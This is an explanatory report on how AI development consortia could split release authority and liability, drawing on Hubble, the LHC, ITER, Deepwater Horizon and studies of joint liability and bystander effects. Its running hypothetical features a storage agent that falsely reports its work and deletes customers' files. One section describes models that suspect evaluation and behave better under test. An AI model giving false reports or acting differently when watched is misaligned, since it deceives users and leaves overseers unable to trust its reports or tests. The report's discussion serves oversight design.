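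Perkin-Elmer and Hughes Aircraft paid NASA $25 million in 1993 to settle the government's claims over the Hubble telescope's mirror, according to Physics Today's *Hubble Space Telescope Makers Pay for Costly Mirror Mistake*. That was less than 6 percent of the $440 million Perkin-Elmer had received for its work. Hughes had bought the optics business four months before the launch and had taken over its liabilities. A company that buys a member of an AI consortium could likewise take on liability for faults that nobody has found yet.

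The companies and NASA never agreed on who had known what. Perkin-Elmer denied any wrongdoing and insisted that NASA had received all the relevant data. NASA's inspector general found evidence that the company had withheld significant information. The head of Hughes said he understood that NASA had known everything Perkin-Elmer knew. A coordinator that reviews a partner's work without examining it closely may therefore give the partner a defence, because the partner can say that the coordinator had the relevant data.

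### Magnets that passed their separate tests

The American laboratory Fermilab built focusing magnets for CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. They were an in-kind contribution, meaning a part, dataset or piece of work that a partner gives instead of money. On 27 March 2007, during a pressure test in the tunnel, an uneven force of about 15 tons broke the supports inside one magnet, which lurched forward.

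The next day, engineers at the two laboratories separately calculated that the supports were too weak. Fermilab (2007) acknowledged that its designers had left the force out of their calculations and that four design reviews had missed the omission. Its director, Pier Oddone, said Fermilab had thoroughly tested every magnet by itself, but never in the arrangement CERN would use (*Fermilab 'Dumbfounded' by Fiasco That Broke Magnet*, 2007). There had been a partial warning four months earlier, when a heat exchanger inside one of Fermilab's magnets collapsed in another pressure test (TapRooT, *Monday Accident & Lessons Learned*).

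Of these failures, this one is most like the storage agent's, because the weakness showed only when the parts were put together. It turned out much better because CERN controlled the tunnel and tested the magnets there before using them, so it could stop and repair them before they did worse damage. CERN managed the repair. Fermilab sent staff to help, looked for other weaknesses in American-supplied parts and promised an external review of its own mistakes.

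Physics Today's *Multiple problems push LHC start to next spring* (2007) reported that CERN had postponed the start of the accelerator by eight months, to May 2008, and that the magnets were only one of several causes. CERN and Fermilab were still negotiating who would pay for the repairs, but the work went ahead. Engineers from CERN, Fermilab and two other laboratories fitted metal braces to all the affected magnets, and Oddone later thanked his CERN colleagues for helping with "not a word expressing disappointment or recrimination" (Fermilab's *LHC triplet repairs complete*). An AI consortium's contract could likewise require partners to help correct a fault at once and settle who pays later.

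### How CERN's experiments work without a commander

CERN runs the accelerator, but the detectors that record the collisions belong to separate collaborations. ATLAS, one of the largest, has roughly 180 member institutions in some 40 countries. Their funding agencies sign a memorandum of understanding with CERN that sets out which institution will deliver which part and how they will share common costs. The memorandum is not legally binding.

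Each institution has a representative on a collaboration board, which elects a spokesperson to lead the experiment. The spokesperson can't order a professor in Osaka to redesign a sensor, because the professor works for a university there. Leaders have to persuade people instead, usually through technical reviews where groups must defend their designs to colleagues from other institutions. CERN and the funding agencies also follow progress and spending through a Resources Review Board. According to minutes from CERN (2007), for instance, the accelerator's project leader told the board that about 2,000 magnets were in place and 16 of the inner triplet magnets were still missing.

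This works partly because the members have strong reasons to cooperate. They all need the same detector, put their names on the same papers and expect to work together for decades. As the host, CERN can also refuse to let a group switch on unsafe equipment on its site.

An AI consortium could easily copy the reviews but not the incentives, because its commercial members may compete with one another and can leave after one model. The partner that owns the data centre is the closest equivalent to a host. If the cloud company trains and runs the model, it can stop either process, but it loses that power when another partner takes a copy of the weights.

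### When a faulty part is the only one available

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States, and they contribute mostly parts made by their own industries. The reactor chamber consists of nine steel sectors, of which Korea was to supply four and Europe five.

In 2022 ITER acknowledged two serious defects: the edges of the vacuum vessel sectors deviated from their planned shape, which would have made them difficult to weld together, and cooling pipes on the thermal shields had begun to crack. All nine sectors deviated to some degree, according to ITER's *Vacuum vessel repair*, because the manufacturers in Korea and Europe had used the same welding techniques. Two suppliers that work in the same way are therefore a weaker safeguard than they appear, and so are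 two AI partners that test a model with the same benchmark.

The manufacturers, the members' agencies and the central ITER Organization could all have checked the parts, but France's nuclear regulator was the first to use its power to stop the work. In January 2022 it withheld permission to weld the sectors together, partly because the first ones did not match the design. ITER's engineers nevertheless lowered the first module, a sector with its shields and magnets, into the reactor pit that May. ITER suspended the assembly of further modules in September, and in 2023 the engineers lifted the first one out and took it apart. They had considered repairing it in place but could not easily reach the edges.

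The repairs included replacing 23 kilometres of pipe (World Nuclear News, *ITER to replace 23km of cooling pipes on thermal shield panels*). Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks* mentioned internal estimates that the reactor could be up to 35 months late, though a spokesman said none of the figures was reliable. In 2024 ITER presented a new plan that moved the start of research to 2034 and added about €5 billion to the cost. The pandemic and design changes also contributed to the delay and the added cost.

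Taxpayers in the member countries fund the project, so they ultimately bear most of the extra cost. Europe pays for almost half of the construction and the other six members pay for about 9 percent each, so countries that had no part in making the sectors still lose time and money. It is less clear how the project and the suppliers split the cost of the repairs.

Assembly has since recovered. ITER installed the sixth module in July 2026, almost six months ahead of the new schedule, and the seventh in late November. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) projects that the last two will be installed by mid-2027.

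A project that relies on in-kind contributions can hardly reject a bad one, because it has no other supplier and everyone is waiting for the part. The ITER Council still said the new plan depended critically on such components arriving on time and with the required quality (ITER). If the cloud company delivered a base model that tended to deceive, its partners would face similar pressure to accept it and hope that fine-tuning would help. They could reduce this pressure by testing early checkpoints, while changing course is still fairly easy.

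### How BigScience and BigCode divided decisions

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open AI projects and found that the division of authority ranged from central control by a company to loose volunteer groups. In most projects, a few selected people took part in the early stages and many more joined after release. Outsiders who might notice a fault therefore usually arrive after the most important decisions have been made.

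BigScience was unusually open from the start. Volunteers formed working groups on subjects such as data, model design, evaluation, ethics and law, and agreed on an ethical charter. The data groups chose sources in 46 human languages and tried to respect the wishes of the people and organisations the texts came from, so the project did not simply publish the whole dataset. Another group wrote the licence under which Hugging Face published BLOOM in July 2022. It allows free use of the model but forbids a list of harmful uses.

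BigCode, which built models for writing software, had clearer leadership. Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow ran it jointly through a steering committee, and outside researchers could join its working groups. The project collected code whose licences permitted reuse, and programmers could ask to have their work removed before training. In May 2023 it released StarCoder under a licence with similar restrictions, along with a tool for checking whether the model had copied its training data.

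Both projects handled rights over data more carefully than many companies did. But their licences control what users may do with a model, so they address misuse rather than alignment failures. The telephone company could obey every clause of such a licence while its agent deleted customers' files. Neither project had to withdraw a model after a serious failure, so they are weak evidence about who could stop such a failure.

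### The Microsoft and OpenAI safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review OpenAI's most powerful models before either company deployed them. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied using the model there, but later confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 during small tests that the board had not reviewed beforehand.

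The journalist Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025) that nobody told OpenAI's own directors about the missing approval. They learned of it when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a board meeting.

The joint board had formal authority, but Microsoft had the model and the users, so it could begin a test without asking. It may also have seemed unclear whether a small trial counted as deployment. A consortium could avoid that ambiguity by requiring approval before anyone outside the project uses the model, even in a small trial. To make the rule harder to overlook, it could also keep the weights on a server that releases them only when the approving body enters its own key.

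Both companies have since set up their own procedures. In 2024 OpenAI gave its board's safety committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, the authority to delay releases. Under a framework Microsoft published in 2025, its executives make the final decision on deploying high-risk models. These procedures make it clearer who decides for each company, but they give neither company authority over the other.

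### Three ways to make the release decision

The four makers of the storage agent could let the coordinator approve its release, give every partner a veto, or appoint an independent panel to decide.

#### The coordinator decides

Giving one partner the power to stop a failure is the quickest method, and everyone knows whom to ask. That partner is also the one most likely to answer to regulators. Companies that drill for oil together usually work in a similar way, with one operator running the well on behalf of the others.

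The coordinator can't be relied on to stop a failure if bad news doesn't reach it or it doesn't want to hear it. The start-up's engineers know that nobody checked the disks, but the start-up gets paid on delivery, so it may not volunteer this. The cloud company, as coordinator, also loses money for every month the agent is late. NASA was in a similar position with Hubble. It could have insisted on an independent test at any time, but its managers were worried about the budget and didn't know about the conflicting test results.

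#### Any partner may veto

A veto lets any partner that holds it stop the release when it has evidence of a failure. If the university discovered the agent's false reports in a late test, it could stop the release without convincing a larger partner.

Vetoes block far more safe models as a consortium grows. If each partner again judges each of the two conditions correctly 80 percent of the time, it approves a safe model 64 percent of the time. Nine partners would all approve it only about 2 percent of the time (0.64⁹). Real partners would agree more often, but they would also have commercial reasons to disagree. The telephone company might block the release to negotiate a lower price, or because a rival would benefit from the model.

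Partners might put so much pressure on anyone who objects that nobody uses the veto. A veto also doesn't help if no partner recognises the danger. Any of JPL's navigators could have asked for a delay, but they didn't know they needed one.

Letting any partner pause the release for 30 days would avoid some of these problems. The partner would have to give its reasons in writing, and the others would have to answer them. A partner could still abuse this rule, but it would gain much less by doing so.

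#### An independent panel decides

A panel of outsiders has no sales to lose, and it can look at the whole agent instead of one partner's stage. France's nuclear regulator had this role at ITER. It could refuse permission without worrying about how a member would react, because its authority came from French law.

A panel that the partners appoint and pay is in a weaker position, because they could replace difficult members or choose agreeable ones from the start. It can also review only what the partners let it see. Perkin-Elmer's inspectors could not question a device they did not know about. Even a panel with full access can make mistakes, as Fermilab's reviewers did in four reviews. The panel's members would need fixed terms, a budget the partners can't cut and the right to run their own tests on the finished agent.

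The best arrangement is probably to let the coordinator make ordinary decisions, any partner order a pause, and the panel decide whether to end the pause. They would all need to apply the same rules to later changes, because the agent might be safe when it can only suggest deletions but dangerous once the telephone company lets it carry them out.

Staff would also need a way to reach the panel without their managers' approval. After the Mars failure, NASA's investigators wanted the next mission's team to feel free to take concerns as high as necessary, and to keep anyone who raised a concern informed until someone had resolved it.

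### After the weights are public

None of these arrangements can undo the publication of open weights. The consortium can warn users and offer a corrected version, but it cannot switch off existing copies or modified models made from them.

A correction may also spread slowly. Linåker and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that developers on Hugging Face gather around a new model and soon move on to the next. Most maintenance there aims to improve performance, whereas work on ordinary open-source software includes more bug fixing. BigScience's licence asks users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of BLOOM, but nobody can easily tell whether they do.

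A consortium that intends to publish its weights therefore has more reason to delay release than one that keeps them. It could first offer the model through its own servers for a few months, watch how it behaves with real users, and withdraw it completely if necessary. This would cost money and annoy developers who want the weights at once, and users of a hosted service may not try everything that later users of the weights will. But it would expose some faults while the consortium could still act on them.

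### Models that suspect a test

Whoever decides whether to release the model has to rely largely on tests, which are becoming less dependable. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that these models are becoming harder to monitor. They increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and some often consider whether they are being evaluated.

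A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, whereas Hubble's mirror kept the same shape whichever instrument the technicians used. The model may also behave well for the same reasons whether or not it suspects a test, and the people deciding on release can't easily tell which is true. Bad test results are therefore still a good reason to stop a release, but good ones are weaker evidence that it is safe. Giving every partner a vote doesn't help much if they all rely on the same misleading results.

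Partners can make tests more realistic, for example by using copies of real customers' disks with the private details removed. They can also look inside the model for signs of suspicion, though this method is not yet dependable. Some checks, such as comparing the agent's reports with the disks, must continue after release, and the telephone company is in the best position to do them.

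## Does shared liability make partners more careful?

Comparing the storage agent's reports with the disks costs money, and the partner that pays for the comparison shares the benefit with all the others. Suppose the four makers agree to split any losses equally. The start-up could run a test that costs $10 million and lowers the group's expected loss, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, by $30 million. The start-up would save only a quarter of that, or $7.5 million, so it skips the test, although the group would have gained $20 million.

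A different split of liability would only shift the problem from one partner to another, as the economist Bengt Holmstrom showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Moral hazard means taking less care because somebody else bears part of the cost. Border's lecture notes, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, give two assumptions behind the result. The first is that payments can depend only on the team's total output, because nobody can observe each member's effort. The second is that the members' shares must add up to exactly that output.

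A partner has enough reason to be careful only if it bears the full cost of any loss it could have prevented. But if the partners' payments must add up to the loss, four partners cannot each bear all of it. If the start-up agreed to bear everything, it would run its test, but the telephone company would have no financial reason to check the agent's reports. With equal shares, the problem gets worse as the number of partners grows. One of two partners would save $15 million and run the test, while one of nine would save only $3.3 million.

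Holmström's solution is to make the partners pay more in total than the loss and give the surplus to an outsider. After a $100 million loss, each of the four makers would pay $100 million, the customers would receive $100 million and the outsider would keep the other $300 million. The start-up would then save the full $30 million by testing. Fines paid to a government work a little like this, because they come on top of compensation. But Holmström's scheme would give the partners a much stronger motive to hide a failure, and the outsider would profit from one.

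Holmström's solution also assumes that partners don't mind risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that it does not generally work when partners are risk-averse. He proposed a "massacre" contract that punishes all members but one after a bad result and keeps the money within the group. This contract can produce the right effort in more circumstances than any other that doesn't involve an outsider, but a university seems very unlikely to sign one.

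### When a court can see who skipped the test

The partners have much better options if they can observe whether the start-up runs the test. The test would save the other three $22.5 million between them, so they could pay the start-up $10 million to run it and still be $12.5 million better off.

A rule based on fault can achieve the same result without a payment. If skipping the test makes the start-up liable for the whole expected loss, including the $30 million the test would have prevented, the start-up will spend $10 million on the test. The rule works only if a court can tell whether the start-up ran the test and knows that it should have.

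Even if customers could prove the omission only half the time, the start-up would face $15 million in additional expected liability and would still run the test. If they could prove it only a quarter of the time, the figure would fall to $7.5 million, the same as under the equal split, and the start-up would skip the test again. Good records therefore affect how careful partners are before a failure and also help investigators afterwards.

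Courts have a harder time knowing which tests a careful developer should have run, because methods for testing AI agents change from year to year. The partners can help by listing the required tests in their contract, but a partner may then concentrate on whatever a court can easily check. For example, a log can show that the start-up ran 500 tests but not whether anyone thought hard about the three odd results.

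### Joint or several liability

In *Joint Tortfeasors* (1998), the law-and-economics scholars Kornhauser and Revesz compared the two main ways of sharing damages. They imagined two firms that dump waste at one landfill, where each additional ton does more damage than the last. Their results depend on whether liability requires fault and whether both firms can pay.

| | Both firms can pay | One firm cannot pay |
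|---|---|---|
| **Liability for fault** | Joint and several liability produces the right care; several liability produces too little | Either rule may be better |
| **Liability without fault** | Both rules produce the same care, which is too little | Either rule may be better |

Suppose a fault rule applies and only the start-up is careless. Under joint and several liability, it pays for all the additional harm. Under several liability, a court might attribute only a quarter of that harm to the start-up and the rest to its partners. The customers could not recover the rest from anyone, because the partners did nothing wrong, and the start-up would again save only $7.5 million by testing. This assumes that the court divides the harm by each partner's contribution. If it compared only the partners' faults, it would assign all the harm to the start-up, and both forms of liability would have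 the same effect.

Liability without fault, as in the EU's Product Liability Directive, works differently because a careless firm can pass on part of the cost of the damage it adds, even when liability is joint and several. Suppose the landfill damage in millions of dollars equals the square of the total tons dumped. If each firm dumps one ton, the damage is $4 million and each pays half. If one firm then dumps a second ton, the damage rises to $9 million. That firm pays two-thirds, or $6 million, so its bill rises by $4 million although it added $5 million of damage. The other firm's bill rises by the remaining $1 million.

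Kornhauser and Revesz mention a remedy proposed by Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson, who would charge each firm for all the damage it added. The firms would then pay more in total than the victims lost, so this is another version of Holmström's solution.

The choice is harder if one partner has no money. Suppose the start-up is insolvent and its part of the agent will cause $60 million of damage whatever the telephone company does. Carelessness by the telephone company would add $40 million, and care would cost it $10 million. If the telephone company has $65 million and is jointly liable without fault, it will lose everything whether or not it is careful, so it has no financial reason to be careful. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect. Under several liability, the telephone company would keep $55 million if it was careful and $25 million if it wasn't, so it would take care.

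If the telephone company had $200 million, it would be careful under either rule, but joint liability would also give it a reason to spend up to $60 million preventing the start-up's share of the damage, for instance by paying for better graders. Joint liability therefore suits a consortium with at least one partner rich enough to survive the likely claims. NVIDIA could survive most ordinary claims over a model, but perhaps not the claims from a catastrophe.

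The partner also needs some influence over the others. *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety*, a paper on the construction industry, favours joint liability where one party can monitor the others, as a main contractor monitors its subcontractors. It finds that proportionate shares suit parties that work independently better. By that standard, joint liability fits a coordinator with the right to audit its partners much better than it fits a university that handed over a dataset and never saw the model.

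### What happened when American states changed the rule

American states provide a rough test of these theories. By 2012, 37 of them had abolished or significantly modified joint and several liability (Marchand 2016, *Does Tort Reform Matter in Environmental Outcomes?*). Because they acted in different years, researchers can compare changes in states that had reformed the rule with changes in states that had not.

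In *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (2012), Daniel Carvell, Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod found that death rates from accidental injuries fell after states restricted joint and several liability. They found no statistically significant effect from caps on punitive damages, or from changes to the rule on whether a court may hear that the victim has already received money from another source, such as an insurer.

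Their explanation, as Marchand summarises it, is that under joint and several liability, a rich hospital gains little by bringing a doctor with little money into a lawsuit, because it will have to pay the doctor's share anyway. Once the hospital owes only its own share, it can reduce its bill by showing that the doctor was also at fault. Doctors then have more reason to fear a lawsuit and take more care.

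Research on childbirth has produced similar findings. Currie and MacLeod had earlier found that caesarean sections and complications fell after states restricted joint liability. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* summarises a study of hospital records from 1994 to 2007 that also linked the reform to fewer preventable complications. But in 2007 Rubin and Shepherd published a study of non-traffic accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000 that linked several other reforms to fewer deaths and did not include joint liability among them. None of these studies was an experiment, and the states that changed the rule may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure.

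The findings give good reason to doubt that joint liability always increases care, but they apply only partly to AI consortia. Doctors and insurers can learn from lawsuits because accidents are common, while a consortium may never have faced a claim. The explanation for the findings also depends on some defendants being too poor to be worth pursuing. If the start-up has money, a cloud company that has paid the customers will still seek contribution from it under joint liability. If the start-up has almost none, the American evidence is more relevant, and the partners might do better to require it to buy insurance.

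A company that can't cover its full liability probably won't buy enough insurance voluntarily. *The judgment proof problem* (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who buys insurance against a $100,000 liability. 70% of the premium pays for losses that the person would never have had to bear.

### Bystanders and colleagues

Economists usually treat each partner as a single calculating agent, but the people who notice a fault are employees, and they may behave differently when others know about it too. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) describes an experiment in which New York students, each alone in a room, discussed personal problems over an intercom. Each student heard what seemed to be another participant having a seizure, but was in fact a recording. The researchers varied how many other people the student thought were listening.

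| Other listeners | Students who reported before the seizure ended | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds |

A larger group has more people who might help, so the victim's chance of getting help fell less than each listener's chance of reporting. If five listeners each had an independent 31 percent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 percent, almost the same as for a lone listener. But the help would come later. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds a lone listener would have reported about half the time and a group of five not at all. Similarly, adding partners to a consortium might not make a warning more likely, and could delay it.

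The groups were small, with 13 students each in the largest and smallest conditions and 26 in the middle one, but later research supports the general result. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly modest effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous situations and when the bystanders knew one another.

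The Psychologist reported an experiment in which a small man became violent towards a woman. 50 percent of participants went to help if they were alone, but only 6 percent did if somebody else was present. When the man was large and looked dangerous, the presence of somebody else made little difference, and the figures were 44 and 40 percent. This is only partly reassuring for AI developers, because an alignment failure may look like a minor oddity in a test score until it does harm.

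Colleagues behave similarly. In *The voice bystander effect*, Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) found that employees were less willing to tell managers about a problem if they thought their colleagues also knew of it. According to Maryland Smith (2019), the business school where some of the researchers worked, they surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, then ran experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. The result held after they accounted for whether people felt safe speaking up and thought it would make a difference. An engineer at the start-up might not mention that the graders never check the disks, because the whole team knows.

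Partners under contract are in a different position from Darley and Latané's students, who were anonymous strangers, could not see or talk to one another, had only minutes to act, and had no assigned duty to help. Partners know one another and have months to ask who is testing what. They can also name one person to report each kind of problem and record whether that person did. Such records can matter a good deal. In 1981 Kipling Williams, Stephen Harkins and Latané found that people who slacked off in a group stopped when they believed that others could identify their individual contributions.

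In other respects, partners may be less likely than bystanders to report a problem. The students risked at most some embarrassment by reporting the seizure. A start-up that reports a fault may lose its next payment, and an engineer who reports one may lose her job.

### Partners who stay away

Liability can also discourage organisations from joining at all. Nuclear suppliers threatened to stay out before governments protected them from claims. The best evidence on what happens when suppliers do leave comes from *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), which studied American makers of medical implants after Vitek, the leading producer of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990.

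Patients whose joint implants had failed sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million, while the material had earned it a few thousand dollars. In a January 1993 letter, reproduced by Galasso and Luo, DuPont told customers that it would phase out sales for permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to supply implant makers and gave fear of lawsuits as their main reason. Many of the rest demanded indemnities and proof that the buyer could honour them.

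Galasso and Luo found that patenting of implants fell by 36 percent after 1990 compared with other medical devices, even when they excluded jaw and breast implants, the products at the centre of the lawsuits. American firms were affected more than foreign ones, which had better access to other suppliers. Patenting of the materials did not fall noticeably, because the suppliers had many other customers.

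Several liability, which limits each defendant to its own share of the damages, would have helped DuPont very little, because it owed no damages in the cases it won and its expense came from defending itself. The rule may therefore not be enough to reassure a university or a cloud company, although it would make them less attractive to sue. A supplier can leave most easily when the project is a small part of its business. A cloud company with thousands of other customers might well leave, whereas NVIDIA has more to gain from a model that increases demand for its chips.

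There is much less evidence on universities and people who donate data. A university earns little from handing over a dataset and has a budget to protect, so it might withdraw even more quickly than DuPont, but this is a guess based on a rather different industry. Liability can instead draw small firms into risky work. Marchand describes research by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990), who estimated that stricter liability for exposing workers to hazards had increased the number of small American firms in hazardous industries by roughly 20 percent. They attributed the increase to large companies moving dangerous work into separate firms with few assets, but acknowledged that other legal changes may have contributed. In a consortium, a large partner could leave the riskiest fine-tuning to a start-up that could never pay for a failure.

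Liability also has benefits that these figures leave out. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024) found that lawsuits over medical devices appear to lead firms to develop safer ones. Their earlier paper did not measure how many injuries the missing implants would have caused, so it can't show that patients were worse off overall.

### What an exemption does to care

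In 1998 the US Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability as long as they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later. Galasso and Luo offer the recovery as an illustration rather than a precise estimate of the law's effect, but it suggests that an exemption can bring suppliers back.

A partner that is exempt from liability, like one with no money, has no legal incentive to be careful. Suppose the university could filter out the forum posts for $100,000 and lower the expected loss by $1 million. If it can't be sued, it saves nothing by filtering. The telephone company would pay for the filtering if it bore the loss, but it would first have to know about the posts. Under several liability, it might not pay even if it knew, because the customers would bear the university's share of the loss.

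The EU's exemption for non-commercial open-source software raises the same difficulty. A company that builds a free model into its product has good reason to test the model but can't easily change how its makers trained it. The makers may still be careful to protect their reputations or because they care about the result, as many academics do.

A legislature could make the exemption depend on care that is easy to provide and check. The university might keep its protection only if it disclosed its sources and filtering rules and reported any problem it knew about. Similarly, a 1996 American statute protects people who give food to charities in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent.

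Copying the condition that Congress set for implant suppliers would be riskier. A university that lost its exemption by helping to design the agent might refuse to look at the start-up's training plan, even if its researchers were the most likely to notice that the graders never saw a disk. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting partners review and test a model without losing their exemption, while holding them liable for any part they build themselves.

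## Who ends up paying?

Once a customer has recovered her whole loss from the telephone company, it makes no difference to her how the makers divide the bill. How much the telephone company can get back from the other three makers depends on what the four promised one another and on whether the other three have the money.

### How partners divide losses by contract

The simplest arrangement is for each partner to pay a share of every loss equal to its stake in the project, whoever caused the loss. This suits a model whose training stages interact, since nobody has to trace the fault. But if the start-up held a 10 percent stake, it would pay only $1 million of a $10 million loss that its own careless grading had caused.

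Contracts often require a partner to bear a loss alone if it resulted from that partner's wilful misconduct or gross negligence, which means carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. Partners may also give indemnities for particular risks, or cap what each can owe the others.

Liability caps can be very low. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to contracts for AI agents, explains that suppliers commonly limit their total liability to the fees the customer pays and exclude lost profits and lost data. Their indemnities are usually narrow and rarely cover harm that an agent does to outsiders. If the start-up supplied the storage agent on such terms for a fee of $2 million, the telephone company could recover at most $2 million from it, and possibly nothing, because deleted files are lost data.

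#### The ICC model contract

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation, publishes a model contract for joint ventures, which it last revised in 2024. The first part of Article 12 covers the members' liability to their client and other outsiders, and the second part covers their liability to one another. A member is liable to the others only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

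Jafari argues in *The Hidden Risks in Joint Venture Liability Allocation* that the gross negligence threshold is too high. In his view, if one member has compensated an outsider and no member broke the agreement, the payment is an ordinary business loss that the members should share in the agreed proportions. If one member's breach caused the loss, that member should bear it. In many common-law countries, a party that breaks a contract owes damages even if it was careful, so requiring proof of gross negligence is a large departure from the usual rule. The requirement also fits badly with other articles of the model contract that give members definite duties and attach consequences to breaking them.

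Jafari would lower the threshold to ordinary negligence and presume that a member in breach was negligent unless it proved otherwise. The model contract has no clause excusing members for events beyond their control, and he would add one.

Suppose the four makers' contract required the start-up's graders to check the disks, but the start-up told them to read only the reports. This is a breach and probably negligent, but it may not be grossly negligent if other developers gave their graders the same instruction. Under the ICC threshold, the other makers would then have to share the cost. Under Jafari's version, the start-up would have to show that it had been careful, which is reasonable because it has the instructions it gave the graders.

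One advantage of a high threshold is that it keeps partners from suing each other over every mistake while they still have to work together. Jafari's rule would work best for duties that the partners wrote down and can check, such as inspecting the disks. If nobody can trace a failure to a breach, the partners would do better to share the loss in proportion to their stakes.

#### Waivers on the International Space Station

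In a 1998 agreement, the partners in the International Space Station (the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European states) waived most claims against one another for damage from the station's operations. If a Japanese cargo craft damages an American module, the United States pays for the repair. Each partner must also obtain the same waiver from its contractors and users, so an American contractor can't sue a Japanese one.

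The waiver covers even gross negligence, but not wilful misconduct, and injured people and their families keep their claims. The Liability Convention still governs damage to outsiders, and the partners have agreed to consult one another on how to divide the cost.

An AI consortium could use a waiver like this for damage to the partners' own property. If a corrupted dataset from the university ruined a training run, the cloud company would bear the cost of the wasted computing, and the start-up would bear the cost of its wasted wages. The waiver would be a poor rule for customers' claims, because the telephone company deals with the customers and would usually have to pay the full amount.

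None of these terms binds the customers, who can still sue whichever maker the law holds liable. The telephone company may have capped its liability in its terms of service, but consumer law often overrides such caps, and the EU's Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability under it.

### Who paid for Deepwater Horizon

The 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which Thompson discusses, severely tested terms like these. Three companies owned the Macondo well. BP had 65 percent, the American oil company Anadarko had 25 percent, and MOEX Offshore, a subsidiary in the Japanese Mitsui group, had 10 percent. The owners' agreement gave BP, as operator, "the exclusive right and duty" to carry out all the work, and its partners could not direct it. BP hired Transocean to provide the rig and its crew, and Halliburton to cement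 the well.

By 9 April 2010 BP was about $60 million over budget and 54 days behind schedule. It drilled the last 100 feet through fragile rock with little or no safety margin, which left debris in the well. The debris damaged the equipment for placing the cement, so the cement went to the wrong place. On 20 April oil and gas entered the well. A pressure test should have revealed the problem, but staff from BP and Transocean misread the results. Transocean's crew then closed the well too late, and poor maintenance kept an automatic safety device from sealing it. Over 87 days, about 3.19 million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico.

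#### How the judge divided the fault

Judge Carl Barbier's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2014) put 67 percent of the fault on BP, 30 percent on Transocean and 3 percent on Halliburton. In his view, BP had been reckless and had time to consider its choices, whereas Transocean's crew made most of their mistakes within minutes, in a crisis BP had created.

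Halliburton's 3 percent share of the fault was for failing to notice warning signs while monitoring the well. Its cement was also unstable, and Barbier called its conduct over the cement egregious, partly because the company had destroyed computer simulations after the accident. But he assigned no fault for the cement because he found that its instability had not caused the blowout. A partner in an AI consortium could similarly deliver bad work and owe nothing for it if the harm came from something else.

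The percentages did not settle who paid, because BP had promised to indemnify both contractors. Barbier upheld those promises. He found, for instance, that Transocean was liable to governments for the cost of removing the oil, but that BP had to cover this cost under the indemnity. The indemnity did not shift penalties to BP, and Transocean paid $1 billion in civil penalties and $400 million under a criminal plea agreement. Halliburton agreed to a $1.1 billion settlement in the week of Barbier's ruling, according to Courthouse News.

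#### What the other owners paid

The US Coast Guard sent its clean-up bills jointly to BP, Anadarko, MOEX and Transocean, each of which was liable for the full amount. BP paid them and then asked its co-owners for their shares. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it billed Anadarko $6.1 billion. Anadarko refused to pay, arguing that BP's gross negligence released it from paying under the owners' agreement. Anadarko sued BP in April 2011, according to Claims Journal's *BP Gets $4 Billion from Anadarko for Oil Spill Costs* (2011).

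MOEX settled first, paying BP $1.065 billion (Dittrick, 2011, *BP, Mitsui reach $1 billion settlement for oil spill*). In October 2011, BP announced that Anadarko would pay $4 billion and give up its share of the lease (BP, 2011). Both sums went towards a $20 billion trust for claims arising from the spill. In return, BP took over most future compensation claims against the two companies, but not penalties. Together they had owned 35 percent of the well and paid BP about 13 percent of the $40 billion it then expected the disaster to cost.

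Almost three years after Anadarko settled, Barbier ruled that BP had been grossly negligent under the Clean Water Act, which sets penalties for oil spills. Arbitrators applying the owners' agreement might have used a different definition, so Anadarko might still have lost. But an exception for gross negligence is worth much less if a partner has to decide whether to settle years before anyone rules on whether it applies.

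Barbier still had to decide Anadarko's penalty. He had ruled in 2011 that the company was not negligent, because access to information about the well gave it no duty to step in. But the Clean Water Act penalises an owner even without fault. *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2015) set the penalty at $50 a barrel, or $159.5 million, out of a possible $3.5 billion. Barbier reasoned that Anadarko had been part of the enterprise that caused the pollution, and that a substantial penalty might make investors choose their operators more carefully.

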